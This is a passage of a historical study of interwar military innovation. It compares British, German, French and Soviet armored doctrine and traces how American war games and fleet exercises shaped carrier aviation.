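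These beliefs produced armored divisions with many tanks and little else. On paper the 2nd Armoured Division had 342 tanks and 10,750 men, or about one tank for every 31 men. At first the army was also short of tanks. In August 1939 it had 60 of the 1,646 infantry tanks it required, and over a thousand of the 1,300 tanks it took to war were light models suitable only for colonial defense.

### The Western Desert, 1941–42

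The problem with having two types of tank became obvious in June 1941, during General Archibald Wavell's failed offensive against German and Italian forces near the Egyptian frontier. One of his two armored brigades had cruisers and the other had infantry tanks. Wavell wrote in his despatch (The London Gazette, 1946) that the cruisers had a speed of 15 to 20 miles an hour and a range of 80 miles or more, while the infantry tanks moved at about 5 miles an hour in action and had a range of 40 miles. The despatch also describes a plan at one point for the brigades to attack a German column from opposite sides. Breakdowns and exhausted crews delayed the slower brigade, and then a German advance against nearby infantry forced it to turn back.

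The British began a larger offensive, Operation Crusader, on November 18, 1941, to destroy the German armor and relieve the besieged port of Tobruk. The 7th Armoured Division, which had grown out of a mobile division that Hobart commanded in Egypt before the war, had three armored brigades and a support group of artillery and antitank guns. The British expected Erwin Rommel, the German commander, to come out and fight this force. When he did not, Haymes explains, Lieutenant General Alan Cunningham went looking for him and the brigades separated. The 22nd Brigade ran into an Italian armored division at Bir el Gubi and lost 25 of its 136 tanks. The 4th stayed behind to guard the infantry's flank. That left only the 7th Brigade and the support group to take the airfield at Sidi Rezegh, southeast of Tobruk.

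The German tanks then attacked in strength. Rommel's Riposte's *Operational Report 7th Queen's Own Hussars December 1941* (2008) reproduces an account by one of the tank regiments involved. Its officers complained that news of the enemy's movements on November 21 came too late for the 7th Brigade to concentrate. By the next afternoon, corps headquarters was urgently calling a New Zealand brigade to Sidi Rezegh. The New Zealand war history on NZETC records that early reports of British success against German armor had been too optimistic, and that a heavy responsibility now fell on the New Zealanders' artillery and antitank guns.

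November 23 was the worst day. Panzer-Abwehr (2018), which follows the Australian official history, puts the German force at 160 to 170 tanks, with infantry and assault engineers. The British had the 5th South African Brigade and the last 34 tanks of the 7th and 22nd Brigades. The Germans overran the South Africans, and the British brigades lost most of their remaining tanks. By the next day the 7th Armoured Division had ten tanks running. The Germans finished with about 100, so they had lost roughly two-fifths of their tanks that day. The British had so few tanks that artillery and antitank guns probably caused most of the German losses.

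The British brought up reinforcements, relieved Tobruk and drove Rommel back in December, so Crusader succeeded, though with heavy losses. The Hussars concluded that tank units must stay concentrated and have field guns under the regimental commander's direct control. They also blamed their equipment, and thought the field guns essential only until British tank guns matched the newest German ones. Historians still dispute how large the German advantage was, but if it was large, sending British tanks into battle without artillery was an even worse idea.

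### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kuo (2022) argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation is most likely to harm an army when the state is already overextended, with security commitments growing while military resources shrink. Senior officers cannot meet the commitments with the forces they have, so they gamble on a radically new capability. Because money is tight, they pay for it by stripping older capabilities before they have clear evidence that the new one works. The resulting force is too specialized to accomplish its missions. It has also lost methods that would have protected it, which its combat units then have to recover under fire.

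Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, tests this by comparing British and German armor in the desert, along with American cases from the early Cold War. According to Chen's (2026) summary of the comparison in *Exploring military UAV innovation strategies*, Britain mechanized earlier and on a larger scale than Germany but expected armor to do the work of infantry and artillery. Germany's army was only partly motorized and still relied on marching and horses, but it trained its arms to fight together. British performance improved gradually once tanks had infantry support again. Tuck (2023) uses Kuo's example to argue that more innovative changes can leave a force with fewer options.

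Britain had a gap between its military commitments and its resources. The empire was larger than ever after 1918, while the army shrank. In 1925 Britain guaranteed the borders between Germany and its western neighbors without assigning any troops to the task, and a year later the service chiefs wrote that they could "only take note of" such commitments.

There is less evidence that the army gambled on armor. Milne refused the armored division in 1928 because he would have had to give up other units, a trade that an army staking its future on armor would have accepted. The 1939 expansion plan called for 28 infantry divisions and only four armored ones. The army was therefore tank-heavy mainly within its armored formations, not as a whole. Fuller's vision also dates from 1919, before the deepest cuts, so shortage did not create it, though it may have made a small mechanized army more attractive.

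Civilians came closest to cutting old forces in anticipation of new ones. In 1922 a committee under Eric Geddes, which the Cabinet had appointed to find savings, argued that tanks and aircraft would reduce the need for ground troops. It recommended disbanding 28 infantry battalions and eight cavalry regiments, and also wanted to cut many of the support services that modern weapons needed.

Megargee puts more weight on the army's own habits. Officers usually spent their careers in one regiment, whose commander trained it largely as he liked, and the army had no good way of spreading lessons between regiments. It did not appoint a committee to study the lessons of the First World War until 1931. The committee wanted more tanks as part of a combined-arms team, but Milne shelved its recommendations. Megargee's account explains better than Kuo's why branches that had worked together in 1918 could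 not do so in 1941, but it explains less well why a conservative army produced such radical tank doctrine.

Imperial policing made specialization difficult, because battalions in Britain had to be able to swap with battalions overseas. It also favored armored cars and light tanks over heavier models. Treasury limits and the government's late commitment to a continental war account for much of the shortage of tanks. In 1934 the government halved the army's allocation and doubled the air force's, and it did not tell the army to prepare an expeditionary force for the Continent until March 1939. The effects lasted into 1941, when the 2nd Armoured Division fought in Libya with 102 tanks instead of 342. But a lack of money does not explain why the brigades separated before Sidi Rezegh. Megargee finds that the army continued to use its forces badly even after it had made up the shortages of 1939–40,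 which suggests that money was not the main problem.

Kuo's description of the harm is therefore more convincing than his explanation of its cause. That explanation also fits Germany poorly. In the 1920s Germany's small, treaty-limited army had to plan for defense against France and France's eastern allies, and Murray finds that this weakness encouraged interest in mobility there too. Germany built its armored divisions only after 1933, when money was plentiful, which Kuo could cite in reply, but its officers had already settled on combined arms by then.

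## Tanks in Germany, France and the Soviet Union

The British wrote a great deal about their tank trials, and foreign officers read it closely. Germany, France and the Soviet Union therefore began thinking about armored warfare with much the same information. By 1936 Germany had three panzer divisions and the Soviet Union had four mechanized corps, while France still treated tanks mainly as infantry support.

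### German doctrine before German tanks

Hans von Seeckt, who rebuilt the German army after 1918, set up 57 committees to study the war. He asked them what situations had arisen that nobody had considered before the war, how well prewar ideas had worked in them, what guidelines had emerged for using new weapons, and which problems were still unsolved. The last question was useful because it let the committees report what the army did not know. According to Murray, only the American headquarters in France made a comparable effort. But Seeckt's committees studied tactics, not strategy, and Murray thinks Germany went on to repeat nearly all its strategic mistakes.

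The German field service regulations of 1921 dealt with the "leadership and employment of combined arms". According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, they instructed commanders to attack, keep up the pace and decide on minimal information, and they emphasized battles in which two forces meet unexpectedly. An army could practice all of this on foot. When tanks arrived, the Germans fitted them into their existing way of fighting, as Posen expects services to do with any new weapon. This worked well in this case because tanks suited the way the Germans already fought.

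In January 1922 the German army tested motorized movement in the Harz mountains. Seeckt approved of the exercise but wrote that "there is still much that is not clear" about the tactical use of motor vehicles, and he ordered every staff to study the report. This inexpensive trial came five years before Britain's Experimental Mechanized Force.

The Germans also needed real tanks to practice on, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. In the late 1920s they and the Red Army opened a secret school called Kama at Kazan, on the Volga. Johnson reports in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration* that it taught more than 200 German and Soviet students to drive, command and maintain armored vehicles, while Krupp, Rheinmetall and Daimler worked on prototypes. The Red Army's head of mechanization listed a Krupp suspension, welded hulls and gun sights among his side's gains. The Germans borrowed the three-man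 turret of the Soviet T-28, which let a tank fire faster and made it easier to command.

Kama's importance is disputed. Johnson argues in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* that almost every tank Germany had in 1939 drew on engineering work done in the Soviet Union. Realnoe Vremya's *Main Wehrmacht's tank became bogged down near Kazan* questions such claims, noting that the joint projects ended after the Nazis took power. Pöhlmann, in *Hitler's Commander General Heinz Guderian and the Evolution of German Armoured Forces*, thinks the Germans learned most from foreign writing on tanks, especially British. Johnson and Pöhlmann could both be right, since German engineers may have learned to build tanks from the work in the Soviet Union while officers learned how to use them from books.

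German officers debated the panzer division from 1929 to 1934. The army set up a trial division in the winter of 1934–35, sent it on maneuvers in August 1935 and formally established three divisions on October 15. Each had nearly 12,000 men, including a tank brigade and battalions for reconnaissance, antitank defense and engineering. Unlike the British Tank Brigade, each also had its own motorized infantry and artillery. The panzer division was supposed to break through the enemy's front, disrupt his command and attack his rear areas, with aircraft in close support, so that the rest of the army could follow.

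### Guderian and his superiors

Heinz Guderian is the main source of the popular story that he saw the tank's potential during the First World War and then fought almost alone against conservative generals until they gave in. His memoir became an American bestseller in the 1950s, according to HistoryNet.

Pöhlmann finds that Guderian never experienced a tank attack in the First World War, although his memoir hints that he did. He joined the motor transport branch in 1922, when jobs for staff officers were scarce. From 1931 he was chief of staff to Oswald Lutz, the inspector of motor troops, and Pöhlmann thinks he would not have got nearly so far without Lutz. He also had able subordinates, including Friedrich Paulus, who later commanded the German army at Stalingrad. According to Weapons and Warfare, Lutz also suggested that Guderian write his famous 1937 book, *Achtung – Panzer!*. According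 to a summary by Lynne Rienner Publishers, Robert Citino, a historian of the German army, gives the main credit for its reform to Seeckt, Lutz and the general and defense minister Wilhelm Groener.

Some German officers did resist, though. Weapons and Warfare reports that one inspector of transport troops told Guderian that motorized units were "supposed to carry flour", and that the next inspector called panzer divisions a "Utopian dream" after the 1929 maneuvers. But Lutz took over the inspectorate in 1931, and Germany had three panzer divisions within six years of the second remark, which was quick for a peacetime army.

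The memoir's main villain is Ludwig Beck, chief of the army's General Staff. In June 1935, before the trial division had held its first field exercises, Beck ran a planning exercise in which three panzer divisions counterattacked a Czechoslovak invasion through the Erzgebirge mountains. He concluded that tanks were weapons of opportunity, best used in limited sectors. Weapons and Warfare notes that the mountains made this result likely. Still, an officer determined to stop the panzer division would hardly have planned with three of them when the army had one. Beck had also studied the British trials and worried about controlling any armored force larger than a small brigade, a reasonable worry after Lindsay's Mobile Force failed in 1934. Pöhlmann adds that a chief of staff had to balance the claims of every branch.

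According to Murray, Guderian survived his abrasive manner because the General Staff encouraged junior officers to speak frankly and because his ideas fitted what most German officers already believed about tactics. The German case looks more like Rosen's theory than Posen's, because officers with standing in the army developed the idea before Hitler came to power, and his money then let them carry it out.

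### Corrections after Poland

The German army entered Poland in September 1939 with panzer divisions and "light divisions", motorized formations with fewer tanks. The light divisions did well on the march, but according to Axis AFVs (2015), their shortage of tanks was a serious handicap whenever they had to fight. The army had already planned to convert them, and after the campaign it turned them into the 6th to 9th Panzer Divisions, which brought its total to ten. Its planners also recognized that Poland had been a poor test. There had been no significant battle between tanks, and in the west they expected to meet stronger antitank defenses and more tanks than Germany had, with better guns and armor.

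### The French methodical battle

French doctrine refined the methods that had worked in 1918. The army still planned to attack, but slowly and after thorough preparation. In the "methodical battle", massed artillery prepared the way, and infantry then advanced in short bounds behind heavy tanks, only when success was very likely and casualties would be low. Senior commanders controlled each step. According to Small Wars Journal, the army spent just 0.15 percent of its budget on communications equipment from 1923 to 1939, because field telephones and couriers were fast enough for a battle at this pace.

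This made sense given French assumptions. One French general estimated that an attacker needed three times the defender's infantry, six times his artillery and fifteen times his ammunition. France also relied on conscripts, whose service fell from three years to two in 1921, to 18 months in 1923 and to one year in 1928, as Doughty records in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*. A tightly scripted battle required less skill from men with so little training.

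It also left little for tanks to do except help the infantry. General J. E. Estienne, who had created the French tank force during the war, called for an early form of armored division in 1922. The High Command instead abolished the tank arm's separate headquarters and put the infantry in charge of tanks. Another general, André Doumenc, proposed large armored units in 1927.

De Gaulle's 1934 proposal was bolder and much harder to accept politically. He wanted 100,000 professional soldiers in six armored divisions, ready to strike across the frontier as soon as war began. The French Left, already suspicious of long-serving soldiers, feared that such an army would also start foreign adventures. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, later said that the large armored units had tempted him but that he was "a resolute adversary" of the professional army. The army's most senior generals opposed the plan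 because they feared that an elite force would take the best men and equipment from everyone else. Debeney predicted that the force would report one brilliant success, then fall silent, and finally call for help in vain. Every war minister from 1932 to May 1940 also opposed the plan.

Doughty concludes that de Gaulle harmed his own cause by tying tanks to a professional army, because the country argued about the professional army and never properly examined the case for tanks. Doughty is probably right about the debate of the mid-1930s. But the army had turned Estienne down twelve years before de Gaulle's book appeared, so de Gaulle cannot be the main reason France lacked armored divisions.

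Posen attributes French caution to the need for British help, while Kier attributes it to the army's conviction that one-year conscripts could not attack. Events in 1935 fit neither explanation well. Hitler announced German rearmament in March, which on Posen's theory should have led civilians to force a change. Reynaud, de Gaulle's ally in parliament, tried and failed because the war ministers agreed with the generals. France also returned to two-year service that year, yet the army kept its mobilization system and its doctrine. Kier can reply that her theory is about beliefs, which had hardened by then. I find her explanation more convincing, since even General Émile Alléhaut, a tank enthusiast, rejected a professional force.

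Despite its beliefs about conscripts, the French army did form some mobile units. Its cavalry developed light mechanized divisions for a faster and more fluid battle, and in July 1939 the army's commander, Maurice Gamelin, called them "more fortunate than the Panzer division", according to Weapons and Warfare. The first of the separate armored divisions came later, in October 1939. Their manual, as Weapons and Warfare summarizes it, prescribed successive objectives, tight control and reliance on other units' artillery. A tank division would therefore fight much as a tank battalion did, but on a wider front.

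### The tanks of May 1940

When Germany attacked on May 10, 1940, France had 2,431 tanks available for the western front and Germany had 2,439, by Doughty's count. These figures exclude British tanks.

German tanks were no better than French ones either. About 1,500 of them were Panzer Is and IIs, small vehicles that carried only machine guns or a 20-millimeter cannon. The French Char B1 had armor up to 60 millimeters thick, which the standard German antitank gun could seldom penetrate from the front. But French tanks had serious faults. In most of them, one man in the turret had to load, aim, fire and command, and many had no radio. More German tanks had three-man turrets, and far more had radios. These design differences reflect doctrine, because an army that expects its tanks to follow the infantry at walking pace has less need for radios or three-man turrets.

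Germany and France also grouped their tanks differently. Germany put its ten panzer divisions into one large armored group, two separate corps and one separate division. France distributed its three armored divisions, three light mechanized divisions and 27 independent tank battalions among eight armies.

### Risk and luck at Sedan

Seven of the ten panzer divisions went through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French considered a poor route for a large mechanized force. The original plan had put the main effort farther north. In January 1940 a German plane carrying part of that plan came down in Belgium, and Hitler approved the Ardennes version the following month. In May the German columns jammed the few forest roads for days, and Allied bombers never attacked them in strength.

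Guderian's corps reached the Meuse River at Sedan and crossed on May 13, but only one of his three divisions got over in strength that day. Murray stresses that rifle regiments with artillery support, not tanks, forced the crossing, while ordinary infantry divisions farther north kept the French High Command's attention on Belgium. Guderian then pushed on toward the coast so fast that his superiors briefly removed him from command, but they reinstated him because he was succeeding. Pöhlmann thinks this kind of disobedience worked only while Germany had surprise on its side and faced weaker opponents. If the French had cut off the narrow German corridor, historians would probably cite Guderian as an example of recklessness.

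Doctrine still affected which army could take advantage of its luck. The French 3rd Armored Division arrived south of Sedan on May 14, when the German bridgehead was still vulnerable. The corps commander spread its tanks along a defensive line about twelve miles long and did not attack. The German gamble could easily have failed against an army able to counterattack within a day, but the French had spent twenty years preparing to fight at a slower pace.

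### Soviet deep battle

Soviet officers had more recent experience of mobile war than the French or Germans, because they had fought their civil war over vast distances with few heavy weapons. They concluded in the 1920s that no single blow could destroy a modern army. *Soviet Operational Art and Tactics in the 1930s* (Glantz 1990) traces how they came to plan successive operations and to coin the term "operational art" for linking individual battles into a campaign. In 1929 the theorist V. K. Triandafillov argued that a month of such operations, to a depth of 150 to 200 kilometers, could bring victory, with tanks and aircraft opening the way.

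Deep battle, the tactical part of the theory, meant attacking the whole depth of a defense at once so that the defender could not bring up reserves and seal the gap, as defenders usually had in 1914–18. One group of tanks would advance with the infantry, a second would support it from farther forward, and a third would drive through to the enemy's artillery and reserves. Once a gap opened, a mobile group of tanks, motorized infantry and cavalry would pass through it, with aircraft overhead and parachute troops landing in the enemy's rear. The army's 1936 regulations also covered larger "deep operations", in which mobile forces were to advance 40 to 50 kilometers a day and infantry 10 to 15.

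Soviet factories built the tanks needed to put this into practice. Johnson reports that annual tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932, partly with German help. The Red Army formed its first mechanized brigade in May 1930. Weapons and Warfare dates its first mechanized corps, with 490 tanks, to 1932, while Glantz dates it to 1931. By 1936 the Red Army had four mechanized corps, six separate brigades, and tank units in dozens of rifle divisions.

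Most of the tanks in these forces lacked the radios they needed to coordinate their movements, and the corps had only one infantry brigade to support two tank brigades. Soviet planners also focused so heavily on attack that they neglected defense against a surprise invasion.

### The purge and the disbanding of the tank corps

*The Red Army and the Terror* estimates that Stalin's purge of the military, which began in 1937, affected at least 35,000 army leaders, through discharge, arrest or execution. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the best-known advocate of deep operations, was among those executed. The surviving officers were mostly junior or orthodox, and they had reason to fear defending his ideas.

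Evidence against large tank formations then began to accumulate. Soviet tank specialists returned from the Spanish Civil War and reported that such units were hard to control and vulnerable to artillery. Weapons and Warfare notes that other observers doubted whether the war was relevant, because it involved few tanks and poor tactics. In September 1939 two Soviet tank corps moved into eastern Poland and suffered badly from breakdowns and supply shortages.

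The evidence on the other side got less attention. In August 1939 Georgy Zhukov used tanks to defeat the Japanese on the Mongolian border, but the army's reviewers dwelt on how long he had taken. He had also used small tank brigades rather than corps.

A commission under Grigory Kulik recommended replacing the four corps with fifteen smaller motorized divisions, and on January 15, 1940, the army abolished the corps and used their tanks for brigades that would work closely with infantry. A corps with nearly 500 tanks and too few radios was hard to control, and smaller formations might have been a sensible remedy. But the Germans had also found faults in their own formations in Poland, and they corrected the weak ones by giving them more tanks. Glantz blames the difference largely on the purge, which had left the Soviet army few people able or willing to distinguish problems with how the corps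 were organized from problems with the idea behind them.

The Red Army changed course again after Germany defeated France. It planned to form 29 new mechanized corps by 1942, each with 1,031 tanks, or about 30,000 in all. The reorganization was far from finished when Germany invaded in June 1941.

### The evidence in 1935 and 1939

In 1935 nobody could have known that armored divisions would defeat a major army. No large tank battle had been fought since 1918, most available tanks were lightly armored, and the British had found big mechanized formations hard to control. An officer could still see that radios were improving, that both German and Soviet officers took armored divisions seriously, and that the only way to learn more was to build one and test it in exercises.

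Germany announced an army of 36 divisions in March 1935, so its first three panzer divisions were a twelfth of the planned total, a substantial but not reckless bet. The Soviet Union bet much more heavily, buying thousands of tanks before it had the radios and trained crews to use them together. France could have formed a trial division on the German scale without accepting de Gaulle's professional army, and I think its failure to do so before the war is harder to excuse than its doubts about what tanks could do.

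By the end of 1939 all three armies had seen Poland fall in about five weeks. Poland was better evidence about mechanized warfare than the Spanish Civil War, which could be cited for almost any opinion and which French officers had cited against mechanization. Still, the Poles had few tanks and faced invasions from two sides. French staff officers who discounted the Polish campaign were right that France was a much stronger opponent, but they went further, and the operations bureau concluded that French tactics needed no change. The French doctrine of methodical battle depended on having time to prepare each move, and the Polish campaign showed how little time a defender might get. France could have started with radios in the roughly seven months it had to act on that warning.

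## Aircraft carriers in the American, British and Japanese navies

Carriers were harder to test than tanks, which an army could try out with a few dozen vehicles and some open country. A navy needed large ships, trained aviators and a fleet to exercise with, and in 1918 only Britain had all three. That July, seven aircraft from HMS *Furious* heavily damaged the German airship base at Tondern, according to Defense Media Network's *Centennial of Naval Aviation Carriers at War*. HMS *Argus* was commissioned in September, which FPRI's *Where are the Carriers* (2021) treats as the carrier's operational introduction. The US Navy got its first carrier, the slow converted coal ship *Langley*, in 1922 and had no other until late 1927. Yet by 1941 American carriers had far more aircraft for their size than British ones, and of the three navies, only Japan's had combined its carriers into a single striking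 force.

### War games at Newport

American officers first fought with carriers in war games at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, where students commanded imaginary fleets under detailed rules for speed, gunnery and damage. In *Winning a Future War* (2017), the naval analyst Norman Friedman examined all the surviving games from the college's senior course and concluded that they made an "enormous, and perhaps decisive" contribution to the fleet that won the Pacific war.

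Admiral William Sims, who returned as president of the Naval War College in 1919, almost immediately ordered rules for aircraft in its war games. Under the 1923 version, a carrier could launch a fighter every 15 seconds but could land only one plane every two minutes. Each landing had a 5 percent chance of wrecking the plane. Two 100-pound bombs destroyed a flight deck, and only a shipyard could repair it. Much of this was guesswork, and the college kept revising the rules as it heard from the fleet and from the Bureau of Aeronautics, created in 1921 to control naval aviation's aircraft design, money and personnel.

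In a war game in early 1924, an American fleet ("Blue") had to escort a convoy from Guam to the Philippines while a Japanese fleet ("Orange") tried to stop it. Each side had one carrier. The players were probably not pilots, but both commanders decided that they needed control of the air first, so each made the other's carrier a main target. Blue kept dozens of fighters in the air and drove off three attacks on its carrier. It then found the Orange carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit and demolished the flight deck, so Orange planes already in the air had nowhere to land and had to ditch. But Blue could not land its own fighters quickly enough to refuel them, and 17 ditched too. Friedman thinks the Blue air commander was almost certainly Joseph Reeves, a captain who was then more interested in battleship gunnery.

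A game for the next class set two large American carriers against six small British ones that carried about the same total number of aircraft. The Americans wrecked four British flight decks and the British wrecked both American ones, which left Britain with two working carriers and the United States with none. A few bombs could disable a large carrier as easily as a small one.

According to Jan van Tol's *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (1997), officers learned from such games that carrier striking power comes in pulses and depends on how many aircraft are in the air, that the side that strikes first has a great advantage, and that the enemy's carriers should be the first target. A battleship's damage accumulates as it fires throughout an engagement, whereas a carrier launches many of its bombers together and then has to wait for them to fly out, attack, return, land and refuel.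 Striking first matters because bombers still in the hangar when an enemy strike arrives may never take off.

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from any game. Suppose a large carrier can send 40 bombers in one strike and a small carrier can send 20. Each bomber has a one-in-ten chance of a hit, independently of the others, and two hits wreck a flight deck. The chance that *n* bombers score at least two hits is

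1 − 0.9ⁿ − *n* × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This comes to 92 percent for 40 bombers and 61 percent for 20. Each carrier strikes once, unless the enemy wrecks its deck before it can launch.

| Who strikes first | Only the large carrier's deck survives | Only the small carrier's deck survives | Neither survives | Both survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large carrier | 92% | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Small carrier | 36% | 61% | 0% | 3% |
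| Both launch before either is hit | 36% | 5% | 56% | 3% |

The small carrier is more likely to win if it strikes first, even with half as many bombers. The size of the strike also matters. If slow deck work let the large carrier launch only 20 of its 40 bombers at once, its first strike's chance of success would fall from 92 to 61 percent. The example leaves out defending fighters and antiaircraft guns. The college included both in its games, but it never found a realistic way to model air combat, and in the early 1930s its president still considered the effect of antiaircraft fire an open question.

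### Reeves and the *Langley*

Reeves headed the college's tactics department until the summer of 1925, when he took a short course that qualified him as an aviation observer. That autumn he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft squadrons, whose only carrier, *Langley*, normally operated eight planes. Reeves gave his pilots a long questionnaire, the "Thousand and One Questions", and told them he wanted to operate 14 planes, and later more.

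Landing was the bottleneck because the crew took each plane below to the hangar before the next one could land. In December 1925 *Langley* needed 35 minutes to land and stow ten planes, which officers considered an excellent performance. Under Reeves, the crew pushed each plane to the front of the flight deck and parked it behind a wire barrier, which protected it if the next plane failed to stop. Once every plane had landed, the crew rolled them all to the back of the deck for takeoff. By August 1926 the average time per landing had fallen to 90 seconds, and Reeves expected to operate 28 aircraft.

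Planes that take off together must all land before the last one runs out of fuel, so the largest number a carrier can operate this way is roughly their flying time divided by the landing interval. With two hours of fuel, an interval of three and a half minutes allows 34 planes, two minutes allows 60, and 90 seconds allows 80. Parking planes on deck also meant the hangar no longer limited how many a ship could carry. At Midway in 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

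Reeves's pilots disliked having a man who was not a pilot tell them to take more risks. Friedman agrees that the new method was more dangerous but thinks the extra striking power justified the danger. He and van Tol both attribute Reeves's urgency to his experience in the games. This is plausible, since planes in the 1924 game had ditched because they could not land quickly enough. But Friedman acknowledges that no record survives of what Reeves thought of that game.

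The results then went back to Newport, where the 1929 game rules allowed planes to park on the flight deck and the 1933 rules cut the landing interval to 30 seconds. The college also circulated what it learned. Captain Conant Taylor (1934) analyzed one game for lessons about aircraft, cruisers and submarines, and a colleague recommended sending his conclusions to all staff and students and to the official mailing list.

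### Moffett and the careers of aviators

Van Tol credits Rear Admiral William Moffett with protecting Reeves from officers who wanted him to stop. Moffett ran the Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933. Those twelve years gave him unusual credibility with Congress and senior admirals, as well as influence over junior officers' careers. The bureau had its own budget, so it could keep working on unglamorous equipment, such as engine starters and the arresting gear that stops a landing plane. *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes how the bureau encouraged companies to develop more powerful engines and then invited manufacturers to design planes around them.

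In the mid-1920s Congress required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators. A young officer could now learn to fly without giving up hope of a major command. Rosen considers this kind of career path essential to lasting change, and it took about as long to produce senior officers as his theory implies. Edwards, writing in the *International Journal of Naval History*, finds that only two American admirals were career aviators when Japan attacked in December 1941. The navy filled the gap with older officers who had come to aviation late, including Ernest King and William Halsey.

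Hone and his colleagues also stress the role of the General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy on ship types and policy. Designers and officers had to defend their proposals at its secret hearings, where serious disputes were usually settled by weighing evidence. The college tested ideas, the bureau developed equipment and the board compared both with the needs of a Pacific war, so the Navy did not depend on any one enthusiast being right about everything.

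The American case generally supports Rosen against Posen, since most of the innovation happened in the 1920s, when no foreign threat was forcing civilians to intervene. But outsiders also mattered. Billy Mitchell, an army general, was campaigning loudly for air power over battleships, and van Tol thinks he and his allies in Congress pushed the navy to turn its ideas into working forces. Coté would attribute this to the navy's fear of losing a mission to another service.

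### Panama in 1929 and Pearl Harbor in 1932

The U.S. Navy tested its methods in the Fleet Problems, large exercises at sea. The big carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* first took part in Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929. One side had to disable the Panama Canal and the other to defend it, each with one of the new carriers.

Admiral William Pratt, a former president of the War College, commanded the attackers. He planned to bring his striking force around by the Galapagos Islands, but the exercise budget did not provide enough fuel for all his destroyers to take that route. Reeves, by then a rear admiral, proposed sending *Saratoga* at high speed with just one cruiser. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX*, the carrier came within 140 miles of the canal and began launching 70 planes at 5:48 a.m. on January 26. They reached two sets of locks at about 7:00 and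 took the defenders completely by surprise. The umpires ruled that the canal was inoperable and that the attackers had suffered no losses to enemy action, although several planes ran low on fuel and had to land and "surrender".

*Saratoga* then ran into the defenders' battleships in fog, and the umpires ruled it sunk. A submarine "sank" it again soon afterward. Earlier, a mistaken report had led *Lexington*, on the defending side, to launch a strike at battleships that were actually only 15 miles away, hidden in a squall, and they opened fire on the carrier. By the rules it should have sunk, but the umpires called it heavily damaged so that it could continue.

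Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the US Fleet, devoted half his report to aviation and worried about the danger to the carriers. Pratt thought that destroying the canal was worth losing one. The exercise supported both views, showing that a fast carrier could surprise a known, fixed target and that a lightly escorted carrier could blunder into battleships in bad weather. It showed very little about how well planes could find and hit a moving fleet under real antiaircraft fire.

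The second famous raid was a mock attack on Pearl Harbor in February 1932. It appears to have been part of Grand Joint Exercise 4, an army-navy exercise in Hawaii in which both big carriers took part. Jones (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, places it in Fleet Problem XIII, which came shortly afterward, and mentions only *Lexington*. Jones finds that official evaluations of the Panama and Pearl Harbor raids emphasized operational shortcomings rather than strategic implications. As late as 1939, King warned in his guidance on carriers against using them for sustained strikes and stressed their limitations while launching and landing planes.

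This caution was reasonable, but the navy could have done more to resolve its doubts. Naval Aviation News describes a Caribbean exercise in which planners treated carriers, cruisers and destroyers as a single tactical unit for high-speed strikes, so the idea of a carrier force already existed. Van Tol is puzzled that the navy then did little to work out how several carriers should operate together. It had few carriers to practice with, but the Naval War College could have studied the question in war games. Reeves, who commanded the whole US Fleet in the mid-1930s, could presumably have asked for such games.

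### *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and the limits of the games

The games also shaped the ships, though not always for the better. In 1927 Pratt, then the college's president, reported that the tonnage allowed by the naval treaties, however it was used, would not provide enough carriers for a war with Japan. Lieutenant Forrest Sherman had studied the problem by moving cardboard planes around model flight decks. That year the General Board replaced a plan for three 23,000-ton carriers with a plan for five 13,800-ton carriers, which would carry slightly more planes in total and launch them faster.

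Congress authorized one of the five, *Ranger*, in 1929. The design sacrificed speed and protection to carry more aircraft, and the navy had turned against it by 1931, three years before the ship entered service. In *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact*, Alvey (2023) challenges the later view that *Ranger* was unfit to fight in the Pacific. He notes that *Wasp*, which did fight there, was no faster or better protected, and that Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered *Ranger* to be ready for emergency combat in 1945. Still, five *Rangers* would have used up the treaty allowance on a design the navy no longer wanted, and building one first let the navy learn this at a much lower cost.

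By then experience from the games and the fleet favored a different kind of carrier. Some officers wanted another carrier to stay beside the battleships and support the planes that corrected the battleships' fire. Harris Laning, the college's president in 1931, argued that such a carrier would be an easy target and that a carrier operating independently needed speed and protection. The result was *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, whose designers put arresting gear at both ends of the flight deck so that planes could still land if bombs wrecked one end. They also included a catapult that could launch planes sideways out of the hangar.

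The flight deck was a light wooden structure above an open-sided hangar, and the crew could patch it after a hit by fixing steel plates over the holes. This helped *Enterprise* fight in nearly every carrier battle of the Pacific war. Friedman traces the feature to the games, in which players constantly lost their flight decks, and Sherman had asked for a deck that crews could repair quickly. But the designers had chosen a light deck for *Ranger* mainly to save weight. The documents mention easy repair so casually that Friedman suspects the designers had only just noticed this advantage. The games helped officers see why such a deck was valuable, but the navy was also lucky to have one already.

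The games also had large gaps. They included almost no submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, and players did not foresee how quickly construction crews could build airfields on captured islands. The college's influence declined after 1934, when the navy moved it from the office of the Chief of Naval Operations to the school system. In July 1938 the General Board ranked a new carrier last among five ship-design projects.

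### Britain

Britain's problems began in April 1918, when the government created the RAF and gave it the navy's aircraft and aviators. The navy did not fully regain control of its aviation until the late 1930s. The officers who had experimented with carrier strikes now belonged to a service that rewarded belief in strategic bombing. Van Tol argues that this deprived the Royal Navy of officers who might have played the roles that Moffett and Reeves played in the American navy. The officers who remained wanted aircraft mainly to find the enemy fleet and correct the fire of British battleships, because the First World War had suggested those uses.

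The RAF and the navy also bought aircraft from the same limited budget, so the RAF consistently opposed putting more planes on carriers. In this case rivalry between services blocked innovation. Friedman adds that the small market for naval planes gave British manufacturers little incentive to develop good ones.

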